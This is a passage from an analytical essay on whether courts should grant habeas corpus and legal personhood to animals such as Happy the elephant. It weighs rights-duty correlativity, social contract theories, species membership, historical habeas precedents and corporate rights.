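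The interest theory supports the elephant's case because Happy, unlike a monument, plausibly had an interest in liberty, or at least in a less restrictive confinement. A group of British legal academics and lawyers argued, in a brief that Wilson summarised, that she could hold a right if a court granted it at least partly for her sake. Many cruelty laws would probably meet this condition too, so the theory extends to any animal whose suffering legislators have tried to prevent for the animal's sake.

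Her case is weaker under the will theory, because an elephant cannot waive a duty or decide to sue. The British group replied that a representative could exercise control on her behalf. The law deals with small children this way, but it makes the theory much less demanding, since a court could appoint a representative for almost anything. A strict will theorist would reject the reply and deny rights to elephants, but would then have to deny them to infants as well.

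Strict will theory comes closest to Peters's position, because a being that can understand and waive a claim can usually understand a duty too. But the theory requires a right-holder to have control over other people's duties rather than the ability to bear its own, and Peters did not invoke it.

### Trusts for pets

New York's law on pet trusts is a practical example of the dispute. In a trust, a trustee manages property for the benefit of someone else, called the beneficiary. Salmond wrote that no animal could own property, even through a trustee. If someone left money in trust for a favourite horse or dog, the trustees could spend it on the animal, but nobody could make them do so, because a private trust needed a beneficiary who could enforce it.

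The New York legislature changed this in 1996. According to the sponsors' memorandum, which Wise quotes, the new statute was meant "to allow animals to be made the beneficiary of a trust". Two years later, in *In re Fouts*, a court described five chimpanzees as the "income and principal beneficiaries" of a trust. In 2010 the legislature removed the word "Honorary" from the statute's title and repealed a twenty-one-year limit on such trusts, so a trust can now last until its last animal beneficiary dies.

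Wise argues that New York already treats some animals as persons, because only persons can be trust beneficiaries and a state statute lets animals be beneficiaries. Wilson concluded only that domestic animals have a right to have courts enforce these trusts. DiFiore viewed the statute as merely a protection.

Wise's first premise is the weak one. The rule that beneficiaries must be persons came from the general law of trusts, and a legislature can make an exception to it without changing who counts as a person. The sponsors wanted to let people provide for their pets, and nothing in the passages Wise quotes suggests they meant to settle the status of chimpanzees. On the will theory, the right arguably belongs to whichever human can enforce the trust.

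Still, the statute is hard to reconcile with the duty requirement. A trustee must use the money for the animal's benefit, and the animal owes nothing in return. On the interest theory, the animal has a right without duties, and on Salmond's definition, a being with even one right is a person, if only for the purposes of that right. The statute does not give a pet a right to liberty, but it shows that New York's legislature could give an animal an enforceable benefit without first asking whether the animal could bear duties.

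### The reply that personhood comes first

Cupp replies that the argument from Hohfeld addresses the wrong question. Hohfeld analysed legal relations between persons and wrote that they must be "predicated of" human beings. His scheme explains what follows if A has a claim-right against B, but the courts had to decide whether a chimpanzee could be A, a question that Cupp says "must precede the Hohfeldian analysis". On this reading, Peters was describing what it takes to be a legal person, and did not mean that each right comes with a matching duty on its holder. Cupp accepts that "not every specific right needs to correlate with a specific duty".

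Wise responds that Hohfeld's beliefs about who was a person have no bearing on how rights work. That is true, but it doesn't answer Cupp's point. The newborn who inherits A's field can hold a claim-right against B because the law already counts newborns as persons. Hohfeld's analysis shows that an elephant's inability to bear duties doesn't logically prevent it from having rights, but it gives a court no reason to grant them.

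The reply clears Peters of a logical error, but it doesn't explain why personhood should require the capacity for duties, and neither does a dictionary definition. Newborns also lack that capacity. Cupp counts them as persons because they belong to a human community whose members normally have it. On this account, Tommy is excluded as much for the community he was born into as for anything he is unable to do. Cupp uses the idea of a social compact to explain why the human community should determine who counts as a person.

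## The argument from the social contract

Peters took a definition of a person from dictionaries and justified it with political philosophy. A social contract is a real or hypothetical agreement among the members of a society, on which their government's authority or their own rights depend. Judges in New York, Connecticut and Michigan have used the idea to reject claims brought on behalf of chimpanzees or elephants. Broadly, they reason that only parties to such a contract have a right to liberty, that a party must be able to accept duties in return, and that animals cannot. The last claim is probably true, but whether the first two are true depends on what the contract is supposed to do.

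### Three judicial versions

According to Peters, society gives its members rights in exchange for their agreement, "express or implied", to submit to social responsibilities. A sympathetic commentary from York University (2015) describes this as an offer in which the state protects those who meet a minimum standard of conduct and may withdraw some of that protection, for example by imprisonment, from those who don't. On this account, autonomy matters because it allows a being to respond to the offer. The account explains fairly well why a state may imprison people who break the law, but it doesn't explain why newborns have rights, since they can't respond to an offer.

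*In re Gault* (1967), one of the cases Peters cited for this exchange, is a poor example of it. The case concerned a fifteen-year-old boy, and the United States Supreme Court held that children in juvenile court have a right to due process. As Wise points out, the justices described a social compact that "delimits the powers which the state may exercise". They used the compact to restrain the state and did not ask what the boy had given in return.

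The declaration of rights in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Constitution of the State of Connecticut* begins, "All men when they form a social compact, are equal in rights". In the Connecticut Appellate Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. R.W. Commerford and Sons, Inc* (2019), Judge Keller explained the clause with a summary of John Locke's theory from an earlier case. People are "born with certain natural rights", and they give up some liberties to a government so that it will preserve their lives, liberties and estates. Keller then quoted Cupp on rights and duties as twin foundations of the legal system, and found it "inescapable" that elephants could not bear the duties that such a compact requires. But Keller's conclusion requires that people get their rights in exchange for taking on duties, whereas in Locke's theory they already have those rights and give up some liberties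 to have them protected.

The same clause had come up in 1837, in *Jackson v. Bulloch*. A slaveholder had brought Nancy Jackson into Connecticut and kept her there for nearly two years, and she asked the state's highest court for her freedom. Chief Justice Williams held that the clause covered only the parties to the compact, and that "Slaves cannot be said to be parties". He thought the constitution seemed to exclude all Black people from the compact, since it denied them the vote. The court nevertheless freed her by habeas corpus, relying on a 1774 statute against bringing slaves into the state. Wise rightly uses the case to show that habeas corpus is available to people outside the compact. But the case supports an elephant's claim less well, because Williams started from the principle that "every human being has a right to liberty".

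In Michigan, Ackerman used the contract to explain why the common law should not change. The writ originally served the king, who was entitled to know why anyone was restraining one of his subjects. The people have since replaced the king, but animals are not members of the political community. Ackerman quoted Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that a covenant with "bruit Beasts, is impossible" because they do not understand human speech and so cannot accept one. Ackerman also quoted Blackstone's remark that a man entering society "gives up a part of his natural liberty" in return for its advantages, and concluded that chimpanzees cannot make this exchange.

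The point about membership is better than the idea that each person earns rights by accepting duties. Political communities do reserve some rights, such as voting, for their members, but habeas corpus has not been one of them. Wise cites a 1797 case in which a federal court released a Spanish-born prisoner accused of treason because he had never become a citizen, and the 2004 decision that let foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay use the writ. In a 1789 case about an enslaved person, New Jersey judges said that the social contract left the state "bound to protect the rights of all who are within its dominion". Cupp replies that foreigners are human, and that society expects them to accept some responsibilities when they deal with it. That is a fair reply, but it makes being human the qualification, rather than membership of the political community.

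Ackerman also quoted Blackstone's description of natural liberty as "a right inherent in us by birth". If Blackstone is right, the exchange explains why a citizen has less liberty than someone living without a government, but not why the citizen had any liberty to begin with.

### Rights before and after the contract

Hobbes, Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau disagree about what people bring to the contract and what they take away from it.

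In Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), people without a government have a "right of nature" to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. In Hohfeld's terms this right is only a privilege, because nobody has a duty to leave anybody else alone. The result is war. To escape it, people agree with one another to give up most of this liberty to a sovereign who can protect them. Hobbes thought they could not give up all of it, and that a person keeps the right to resist anyone who comes to kill, wound, chain or imprison them. On Hobbes's account, the liberty closest to the one at stake in habeas corpus exists before the contract and survives it.

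Hobbes's sentence about beasts comes from his chapter on contracts, and its point is only that a promise needs someone to accept it. In the next paragraph he says that people cannot covenant with God either, except through an intermediary, and he did not conclude from this that God had no rights.

In his chapter on civil law, Hobbes wrote that there is no law over young children, "natural fools" and madmen, any more than over animals, because they never had the power to make a covenant or understand its consequences. He still allowed guardians to represent these people, and once a government existed to authorise it, an overseer could represent a hospital or even a bridge. If a judge used the passage on civil law to decide who may seek habeas corpus, young children would be excluded along with animals. The passage on guardians would let a sovereign give almost anything a representative in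 court.

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) is closer to what American judges usually have in mind. Locke argues that even without a government, a law of nature forbids people to harm one another's "life, health, liberty, or possessions". These natural rights are claim-rights, since everyone else has a duty to respect them. People set up a government because they need known laws, impartial judges and reliable enforcement, and they give up the power to punish wrongdoers themselves. Children are under their parents' authority until they can reason, and people who never gain that ability stay under a guardian's care. Neither group has to agree to the social contract to be protected from murder.

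Rousseau is the closest of the three to Peters. In *The Social Contract* (1762), each person hands over every right to the community, losing natural liberty and gaining civil liberty and secure property, so a citizen's rights do come from the agreement. But in the preface to his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Rousseau had argued that animals, though unable to recognise natural law, should have some share in natural right because they are sentient, and that this entitled them at least not to be mistreated needlessly. He did not extend this to a right to liberty.

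The courts treated two theories of the social contract as one. A contract may create rights, as Rousseau's does for citizens, or it may protect rights that people already hold, as Locke's does. An inability to make contracts would exclude a being only from the rights that a contract creates.

### Who makes the contract and whom it protects

Twentieth-century philosophers mostly gave up the story about leaving a state of nature and used the contract as a thought experiment. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs. He held that society owes equal justice to anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and a conception of their own good, and he counted infants because they have the potential for both. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong,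 and that their capacity for pleasure and pain gives people duties of compassion, but he put those duties outside the theory of justice and saw no natural way to extend the contract to cover them. Rawls therefore supports the courts in leaving animals out of the contract, but not the idea that the contract accounts for everything people owe to others.

Martha Nussbaum, who later filed briefs for the Nonhuman Rights Project's animals, argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories fail to separate the question of who designs a society's principles from the question of whom the principles are for. Contract theorists imagine the designers as rough equals who cooperate because each gains from it. Anyone who could not take part in the bargaining, such as a person with a severe cognitive disability, is then left out or considered only later. Nussbaum saw no need for this, because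 adults can write rules for the benefit of those who can't write any, as they do when they set up a trust for a child. If she is right, an elephant's inability to negotiate doesn't settle whether the negotiators should protect it.

Some contractualists have tried to extend the social contract to animals. T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A chimpanzee can't reject a principle, but a trustee might do so on its behalf, a possibility Scanlon describes in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) without endorsing it. Wise cites those pages for the modest claim that contractualists "may" include animals. Mark Rowlands went further in *Animal Rights* (1998). Rawls's veil of ignorance keeps contractors from knowing their own talents, because nobody deserves the talents they are born with. Nobody deserves to be born rational or human either,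 so Rowlands would hide those facts too. Contractors who might turn out to be chimpanzees would presumably consider how their principles affect chimpanzees, including whether they allow them to be caged.

Peter Carruthers argued in *The Animals Issue* (1992) that morality is a system of rules that rational agents construct for themselves. The contractors must therefore know that they are rational, and the rules give animals no direct protection. His reasons for protecting every human being were practical. He thought that no sharp line separates rational adults from infants or people with dementia, and that a society that tried to draw one would be dangerous and unstable.

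Rowlands and Carruthers disagree about whom the contractors must consider, and the idea of a contract does not settle the question for either of them. Rowlands needs a reason why the contractors should not know whether they are chimpanzees but may know that they are not oaks. The natural reason is that chimpanzees have experiences, which is a claim about sentience. Carruthers has to assume beforehand that morality exists for rational agents. A court that appeals to "the social contract" must also decide whom the contractors have to consider.

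### Cupp's legal contractualism

Wise accuses Cupp of confusing the social contract with a philosophical contractualism that denies rights to everyone who isn't a rational agent. Cupp denies that he is applying an academic theory. He writes that courts do not follow "the shifting sands" of philosophers' opinions and that the American founders treated Locke's ideas as a useful tool. His claim is about how American society understands itself, and it rests on an ideal of moral agents who together make rules that bind and protect them. He cites the Declaration of Independence's statement that governments exist to secure rights and take their powers from the consent of the governed.

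This argument is more plausible than the one in Tommy's case. It doesn't require anyone to have actually agreed to a contract. Law works because most of the people it protects can also understand it, obey it and hold one another to it, and personhood marks membership of the community that makes this possible. Humans who lack those abilities belong to that community as other people's children, parents and spouses.

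Cupp also answers the comparison with slavery. He quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who wrote in 1999 that enslaved people "can and should become full members of society; animals cannot and will not." Nancy Jackson was outside Connecticut's compact because other people had kept her out, whereas no reform would enable an elephant to join. This difference is probably the best reason to distrust an argument that moves directly from slavery to animals. But it doesn't show that a being that can never join has no claim to liberty, since some severely disabled people will never be able to take on legal duties either.

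Instead of personhood, Cupp wants a continuing focus on human responsibility. He thinks it "unrealistic and undesirable" to regard present animal protection laws as adequate. There is a decent case that duties would protect animals better than rights would, though his brief does not go that far. Legislators can write duties that cover pigs and hens without requiring an expert to prove in court that these animals are autonomous. They can specify how much space and company the animals must have, and they can pay for inspectors. Habeas corpus, by contrast, would free one animal at a time, starting with the species whose minds most impress judges.

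If animals are protected by welfare statutes instead of rights, as Cupp prefers, they get only what legislators choose to give them, and the statutes allowed Tommy the chimpanzee to be kept in a cage. Animals could have rights while people also have responsibilities towards them. Children, for example, have a right to liberty, and adults have statutory duties to look after them. Cupp's preference is a good reason to improve the statutes, but a court could accept it and still grant a writ of habeas corpus.

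### The replies

In *Brief of Amici Curiae Philosophers*, fourteen philosophers (Comstock, Donaldson and colleagues, 2021) supported Happy the elephant by disputing the premise that the right to liberty comes from the social contract. On their reading, Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau all hold that people have natural rights before any agreement, and that the contract turns persons into citizens. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution likewise distinguishes persons from citizens. Only persons can make the contract, so it can't be what makes them persons. Nor does it follow that every person must be a party to it.

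That is a good answer to Peters. The philosophers are less convincing when they argue that Happy also meets the standard for contractors, who need only be rational and autonomous. They define rationality as the ability to advance one's own interests. An elephant that works out how to reach food has that ability, but it can't consider an offer to give up some liberty in return for legal protection. If persons who aren't contractors can have rights, Happy did not need to be a possible contractor.

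The history of social contract theory also gives a zoo animal's claim to rights less support than it seems to, because showing that rights come before the contract does not show who has them. Hobbes's natural right imposes no duty on a zookeeper. Locke's would, but he denied it to animals. He wrote that people may not destroy one another as if they were made for one another's uses, "as the inferior ranks of creatures are for ours".

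Wilson mainly disputed the premise that only parties to the contract can hold rights. Children and profoundly disabled adults cannot enter a contract, yet they have rights. He anticipated the reply that they have rights because they belong to the human species, and answered that under contract theory, some members of a species cannot bind the others without their consent. In a footnote, he questioned whether the contract creates rights at all, calling it a "tortuous (though not impassible) route" from giving up freedoms to gaining them.

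Wilson's own explanation is that people grant rights to children and disabled adults "simply because we, as a society, want to". On this view, elephants need not pass any test of reciprocity, but the view also invites an objection. If rights depend on what society wants, DiFiore could reply that legislators have so far wanted cruelty laws and licensed zoos. Wilson treated whether courts or legislatures should decide as a separate question.

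In her dissent from the Michigan Supreme Court's refusal to hear the chimpanzees' appeal, Welch attacked both premises. She answered the claim that the contract is the source of rights by quoting a brief by Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner, who wrote that no classical theorist "ever claimed that basic rights arise from the ability to bear duties". She objected that requiring a rights-holder to be able to make the exchange would deny the writ to people who cannot make decisions because of age or infirmity. She also called Blackstone's and Hobbes's views "antiquated". That complaint is weaker, because she relied on Locke, who wrote before Blackstone was born. The sections of the *Second Treatise* she cited include the line about inferior creatures.

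Welch would have heard the appeal to explore whether what scientists now know about chimpanzees should change the law of habeas corpus. Her objections are enough to support hearing the appeal, but she did not conclude that chimpanzees have a natural right to liberty.

Ackerman can answer the objection about infants because he wrote of "mankind's capacity" to accept duties, so an individual infant's incapacity would not matter. Peters had said much the same about human beings "collectively", and so had Cupp. But no infant has agreed to anything, even if other humans can accept duties. This reply gives infants the right to liberty because they are human, so the contract no longer determines who is protected.

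## The argument that liberty belongs to humans as humans

Habeas corpus protects newborn babies and adults in comas, though neither can bear a legal duty or agree to a contract. Fahey wrote in 2018 that nobody would think it improper to seek the writ for "one's infant child or parent suffering from dementia", and Wilson later quoted the passage in Happy's case. A judge who turns away a chimpanzee because it cannot bear duties therefore needs another reason to treat the baby differently, and judges have generally answered that the baby is human.

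### From the group to the individual

Peters gave this answer in a footnote to the decision in Tommy's case. Peters wrote that some humans are "less able to bear legal duties or responsibilities than others", but that "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility", so the decision did not limit any human being's rights. In 2017 Webber similarly described infants and comatose people as "still human beings, members of the human community". In Happy's case, DiFiore wrote that the human species can accept duties, whereas animals can do so "neither individually nor collectively". Ackerman quoted that sentence in Michigan.

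Peters needed the footnote because the rest of her reasoning would have denied infants the writ. In the main text, Tommy loses because he cannot bear duties, but the footnote changes the test so that a being's own inability doesn't matter as long as others in its group can bear them. Peters did not explain why other people's ability to bear duties should give a baby a right.

On Peters's account, judges assess rights collectively but duties individually. A prosecutor could not charge a two-year-old with arson on the ground that human beings, collectively, can be responsible for fires, because the court would consider whether that child could be responsible. There may be a good reason for the difference. It is unjust to punish people who could not have understood the law, but they may still need its protection, and the same reasoning applies equally well to a chimpanzee.

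The footnote's argument also depends on the assumption that the relevant group is the species. Tommy and Peters are both mammals, and mammals can collectively bear legal responsibility too, since some of them can bear it individually. Comstock and colleagues pointed out in their brief for Happy that species is only one level of biological classification, and that biologists can disagree about whether to rank a group of related organisms as a subspecies, a species or a genus. The fact that some members can bear duties is not a reason to choose the species, since it is equally true of the larger groups, though a court may have other good reasons for that choice.

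### The argument from overlapping capacities

Advocates for animals have turned the example of infants into an argument of their own. Philosophers usually call it the "argument from marginal cases", an unfortunate name, since the supposedly marginal cases are children and disabled people. It can be set out like this:

1. Every human being, from birth, has a right to liberty, including infants and adults with profound cognitive disabilities.
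2. Some of these humans have no relevant capacity that an elephant lacks.
3. Whether a being has the right depends on its own capacities.
4. An elephant therefore has a right to liberty.

No judge in these cases disputed the first premise, but an infant's right to liberty is limited. Parents may put a baby in a cot, so the right protects the baby only against the wrong sort of custody.

The second premise is harder to accept about infants than about some adults, because most infants will grow up to reason and bear duties. Someone who thinks potential matters can distinguish a baby from an elephant on that ground, but not an adult whose profound disability is permanent. Comstock and colleagues argue that evolution makes overlaps between species likely, since individuals vary within every species and related species have much in common. Evolution can also give distant species similar traits,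 such as the camera-like eye of humans and octopuses. They conclude that a court has to look at what an elephant can actually do.

*Philosophers Amicus Letter* (2023) makes the bolder claim that no non-arbitrary idea of personhood includes every human after birth and excludes every other animal. Having forty-six chromosomes fails as a test because most people with Down's syndrome have forty-seven. Having human parents would include every living human and no elephants, but the philosophers would call that test arbitrary, as Comstock and colleagues do, because having human parents seems to have nothing to do with an interest in liberty. Whether it is arbitrary depends on the third premise.

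DiFiore rejected that premise, writing that autonomy, intelligence and emotion "are not what makes a person detained qualified to seek the writ". Comstock and colleagues, who support the Nonhuman Rights Project, treat autonomy as sufficient for personhood but not necessary, so a baby could be a person for some other reason. If that reason is being human, it does not apply to an elephant.

The example of infants is therefore a much stronger argument against the duty requirement than for an elephant's right to liberty. If infants have a right to liberty but cannot bear duties, then the right does not depend on bearing duties, whatever explains why infants have it. To show that Happy also had the right, her supporters needed the third premise and an answer to people who think that being human matters in itself.

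### The nature of the human kind

Cupp (2020), in *Notice of Motion*, opposed Happy's petition with a fuller version of Peters's footnote. He argues that moral agency, the ability to understand and answer for one's conduct, is normal among humans and never found in animals. Cupp thinks people who lack it are "first and foremost humans" and keep the status that goes with being human. He quotes the philosopher Carl Cohen, who wrote that people whose disabilities prevent them from acting as moral agents "are not for that reason ejected from the human community".

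Comstock, Lerner and Singer, in *Why the Court Should Free Happy*, reply that this view violates human equality. Most people would have rights because of their own moral capacities, while a profoundly disabled person would have them only through a relationship to everyone else. They add that people have often tied rights to group membership, as racists and sexists did, and have always been wrong.

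Cupp can avoid the first objection by holding that everyone's rights, including a judge's, come from belonging to the human kind. This treats all humans alike, but it also makes a judge's own moral agency irrelevant to her right to liberty, which is strange if moral agency is what makes the human kind special. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), imagined a chimpanzee whose brain had been altered so that it developed a mind like a human child's. If rights depended on kind, this animal would have no more claim to liberty than any other chimpanzee, which is hard to believe. Cupp could fairly reply that courts make rules for the animals that exist.

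The comparison with racism is weaker in one respect, because racists were wrong about what their victims could do, whereas Cupp is probably right that elephants cannot answer for their conduct in court. But even a true generalisation about a group would not have justified denying liberty to a member it did not fit. This stronger part of the objection is a reason to consider Happy individually rather than elephants in general.

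Another defense of the species line treats it as a practical rule. Legislators set a voting age because testing everyone's political judgment would be slow, expensive and open to abuse. Courts could likewise treat being human as a reliable sign of a serious interest in liberty. This is a good reason to protect every human without a test, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else, because such a rule must also be judged by how it treats those it wrongly excludes. The voting age excludes a mature seventeen-year-old for a year at most, while the species line excludes an elephant for life.

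### Human solidarity

Cupp's other defence concerns relationships. Denying rights to an adult with a severe cognitive impairment would also harm that adult's family, and everyone knows they could become impaired themselves. These are good reasons to protect every human being, but they have no bearing on whether elephants should have rights.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He thought people do not have to justify their loyalty to one another from a neutral point of view outside human life. In "At the Margins of Moral Personhood" (2005), Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has a profound cognitive disability, compared belonging to the human species with belonging to a family. Parents' love for a child doesn't depend on how rational the child is. Kittay also objected strongly to philosophers who rank people like her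 daughter alongside animals.

Loyalty of this kind explains why people may do more for other humans than for elephants, but it is less clear whether it allows them to confine elephants. A mother may spend all her money on her own child, but her loyalty does not entitle her to lock up a neighbour's child. To justify confinement, a defender of solidarity must also claim that outsiders have no right to liberty, and that does not follow from loyalty to insiders.

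Comstock and colleagues argue instead that Happy had become a member of a human community, because humans took her from her own herd as a calf and she then depended on human keepers for four decades. They rely on what they call the wide view, that someone is a person through relationships of dependence, trust and communication with others, and cite Kittay among the philosophers of disability who support it.

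If dependence on human keepers made an animal a person, a pet rabbit would qualify, but a wild elephant that had never met a human would not qualify until somebody captured it. The argument also uses Kittay's ideas for a purpose she would probably resist, since she defends the moral importance of species membership. But Cupp's account has a related weakness. An abandoned baby with no known relatives has few of the bonds he describes, yet nobody thinks its right to liberty is any weaker. He can include the baby only by falling back on the fact that it is human.

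### The danger to disabled people

Cupp's most serious worry is that a capacity test for animals could eventually harm humans. If judges recognise elephants because of their intelligence, they may start to consider people's intelligence too. He writes that this would open a door that "swings in both directions". He quotes Gerald O'Brien, a disability scholar, who warned in 2003 that comparing disabled people with animals may "unwittingly dehumanize" them and help to justify mistreating them. Similarly, DiFiore said that Wilson seemed to want a test of "functional intelligence" for animals that no court could apply to humans.

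Logically, a court could avoid this danger by holding that either being human or being autonomous is enough for the right to liberty. Humans would then not have to prove their autonomy, and recognising an elephant's right would not take the right away from anyone. The philosopher DeGrazia (2023) takes a similarly inclusive view, arguing that elephants' characteristics make them at least "borderline persons" and that this justifies giving them full moral status. His argument does not raise the standard for humans.

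Cupp fears how attitudes might change over generations, and a logical answer can't rule that change out. The history of eugenics, in which governments sterilised people whom officials judged mentally unfit, is a good reason to take his fear seriously. But he offers no example of a human who lost protection because an animal gained some, and O'Brien says only that the comparison "may" do harm. Disabled writers also disagree about the comparison. Sunaura Taylor, a disabled artist and writer, argued in *Beasts of Burden* (2017) that the habit of measuring worth by rational ability has hurt both disabled people and animals.

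Requiring legal persons to be able to bear duties is itself a demanding capacity test. Judges who fear that such tests threaten disabled people have good reason to avoid this one, rather than adopt it and exempt humans in a footnote.

### "Because they are humans"

DiFiore's main argument was that habeas corpus protects people "because they are humans", whose basic rights to liberty the law already recognises. This argument did not need a capacity test. Rivera called it "question begging in its purest form". As she saw it, the majority had said that animals cannot use habeas corpus because they are not human, and that humans can because they are not animals. She added that humans are animals and that the majority never explained why one kind of animal may use the writ and another may not.

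DiFiore's sentence is not circular if she meant it as a description of existing law, because New York's courts had recognised a right to liberty in humans but never in an elephant. Happy's lawyers, however, were asking the court to develop the common law, and a description of the law so far cannot settle whether it should change. If DiFiore meant the sentence as a justification, it is circular without a reason why being human matters, such as those Cupp offers. She mentioned the collective capacity for duties later in her opinion, but here she relied on humanity alone.

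The three cases she cited for the sentence do not supply what is missing. Wilson checked them and found that none concerned an animal. In one, an agricultural company had tried to use habeas corpus to stop the army from conscripting an employee, and lost because it was complaining of an injury to itself rather than to the employee. Another described the writ as a remedy by which "a man is restored" to liberty. Wilson observed that these words no more exclude animals than they exclude women or children. That is right about the words, although judges of the time would not have expected them to cover elephants.

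### Enslaved people, married women and Standing Bear

Rivera also objected that if prisoners needed a right to liberty "recognized by law" before they could use the writ, courts could not have freed people whom the law treated as property. She and Wilson relied on a series of old cases to show that courts had allowed people to use habeas corpus before they had legal status.

The best-known case is that of James Somerset, whom Charles Steuart bought in Virginia and took to England. Somerset escaped, and Steuart had him seized and put on a ship bound for Jamaica, where he was to be sold. Three abolitionists petitioned for habeas corpus, and Lord Mansfield freed him in 1772. Mansfield called slavery "so odious, that nothing can be suffered to support it, but positive law", meaning law that some authority had laid down. But he ruled only that Steuart's stated reasons for holding Somerset were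 insufficient. Mansfield had also granted writs to get enslaved men out of the navy, explaining that the purpose was to return the men to their masters.

The New York case began in 1852, when Juliet Lemmon stopped in the state with eight enslaved people on the way from Virginia to Texas. Louis Napoleon, a free Black New Yorker, petitioned for their release. Judge Elijah Paine freed them on the grounds that a New York statute emancipated enslaved people whose owners voluntarily brought them into the state, and that nobody could own a slave under the law of nature. New York's highest court upheld the decision in *Lemmon v. People* in 1860. Wilson noted that DiFiore had publicly praised Paine as "courageous" and "heroic".

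Married women had a different legal disability called coverture, which suspended a wife's legal existence during marriage and merged it into her husband's. English judges still used habeas corpus to free wives from their husbands. Catherine Marsden's husband had locked her in a hayloft, and Michael Lister had kidnapped his wife, Lady Rawlinson, as she left church. The judges accepted that a husband had coercive power over his wife, but held that Lister had weakened his claim by signing a separation agreement. In *Abbott v. Abbott* (1877), Maine's highest court ruled that a woman could not sue her former husband for forcibly taking her to an asylum, because the law had treated them as one person, but added that a wife could still use habeas corpus if someone unlawfully restrained her.

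After the federal government moved the Ponca people from their homeland, Standing Bear, a Ponca chief, led a group back towards it, and the army arrested them. The government argued in 1879 that Native Americans were not "persons" who could seek habeas corpus. Judge Elmer Dundy disagreed and released the group. He relied on Webster's dictionary, whose definitions of a person included "a self-conscious being" and "an individual of the human race".

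Wilson concluded from cases like these that a judge may use the writ to give a prisoner rights whether or not the law already counts that prisoner as a person. Ackerman drew the opposite lesson in Michigan, where the Nonhuman Rights Project cited slavery and the position of women. He called these episodes "failures to honor human personhood, not expansions of it beyond the human species". In his view, slavery was wrong because the law let people treat persons as property. He noted that even the US Constitution referred to enslaved people as persons, since it counted "three fifths of all other Persons" when dividing seats in Congress. The organisation had also cited no authority that women were not persons at common law.

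Ackerman is right about whom the writ protected, since every prisoner in these cases was human. The dictionary definition Dundy cited also supports Ackerman's argument at least as well as it supports the case for an elephant. But the three-fifths clause is poor evidence of respect for anyone's personhood, because it gave slaveholding states more seats in Congress without giving enslaved people anything. It does show that a legal system can call someone a person and still deny them almost every right that matters.

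The dissenters are right that prisoners could use the writ even when they were someone's property or could not sue. So the argument that animals cannot use it because they are property fails without a reason to treat them differently from enslaved people. Ackerman's reason was that enslaved people were human. Without that reason, his long account of animals as property does little to show that they cannot use the writ.

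Rivera overstated how far these courts had gone beyond existing law. She wrote that New York's judges freed the eight people in *Lemmon* without any recognition of their fundamental rights, but by Wilson's own account a statute had emancipated them. Mansfield found no English law that authorised Steuart to hold Somerset, and Lister had signed away some of his power over his wife. In each case, the judges could say that the captor had no legal authority. The zoo's authority over Happy came from statutes and property law that were still in force, so ordering her release would have gone further than these precedents.

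### Whether the comparison demeans

Wilson agreed that the comparison DiFiore called "odious" can do harm. White Americans had long likened Black people to animals to justify enslaving them. The 1904 St. Louis World's Fair, which exhibited Ota Benga, also displayed people from the Philippines whom newspapers compared to monkeys. Some animal advocates have repeated the insult. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, an American campaign group, once showed a photograph of a lynched Black man beside one of a cow hanging upside down during slaughter. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, responded by asking whether the group thought racists should keep lynching people for as long as animals were butchered for meat.

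Wilson thought such campaigns trivialise slavery and further dehumanise the people whose suffering they use. This was one reason he wanted to drop the question of whether an elephant is a person. A court could then say plainly that elephants are not human and ask what people should do for them. He quoted Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery. In 1873 Douglass told an audience of Black farmers in Tennessee that slavery had encouraged brutality towards farm animals, and that a horse is "in many respects like a man", with memory, affection and a limited power of reason. Douglass was comparing horses with human beings in general, not with the people whom slaveholders had treated as livestock.

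Rivera answered DiFiore more directly, denying that she had equated anyone with an elephant and saying that she had cited the cases to show how flexibly judges had used the writ. Her defence is partly fair, because a lawyer can point out that property status did not defeat Somerset's petition without saying that Happy resembled Somerset. But the precedents make an elephant eligible only if excluding her is also a mistake about who deserves liberty, and an advocate who argues this is comparing the captives as well as their legal status.

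The argument from overlapping capacities raises the same difficulty for disabled people, because its second premise compares the capacities of some of them with an elephant's. An advocate who only wants to refute the duty requirement does not need that premise, because babies have a right to liberty and no duties.

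## What corporations are granted and what they are refused

Corporations have sought rights in American courts since the early nineteenth century, with far more success than lawyers for elephants and chimpanzees have had. Comparing an animal with a company also demeans nobody. In Happy's case, Rivera called the corporation "a legal fiction created to benefit some humans". She argued that a legal system that gives corporations constitutional protection can also let an autonomous animal ask a judge to review its captivity. DiFiore called the comparison "inapt and unavailing".

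Corporations have some of the rights that a human baby has and lack others. The table shows the general rules in American law, though details vary by state.

| Right | Corporation | Human infant | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Yes | Yes, though an adult manages it | No |
| Suing | Yes | Yes, through a guardian or next friend | No, unless a legislature allows it |
| Contracting | Yes | Through a guardian; older children can usually cancel their own contracts | No |
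| Free speech | Yes, including political spending | Yes, but of little use yet | No |
| Religious exercise | Yes for churches; by statute for some businesses | Yes, but parents mostly decide | No |
| Privacy | Some protection from searches, but no "personal privacy" in federal records law | Yes | No |
| Refusing to incriminate oneself | No | Yes, though too young to prosecute | No |
| Habeas corpus | No | Yes | No |

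Corporations and animals differ most in their rights to property and contracts. A corporation can buy, insure and sell an elephant, which cannot own anything itself. The elephant's inability to manage property is a poor explanation for this, because babies and corporations also need people to act for them. A baby can own a house because the law provides a guardian to manage it, and a corporation relies on its directors and employees. The law could also provide a representative for an elephant if legislators or judges saw a reason to.

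### Constitutional rights

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". Lawyers usually trace its application to companies to *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), a dispute about taxes on railway property. Before the lawyers spoke, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the justices did not want to hear argument on whether the clause covered corporations, because they all thought it did. The court's reporter printed this remark in the summary above the opinion. The opinion did not decide the question, and the railway won because state officials had wrongly taxed its fences.

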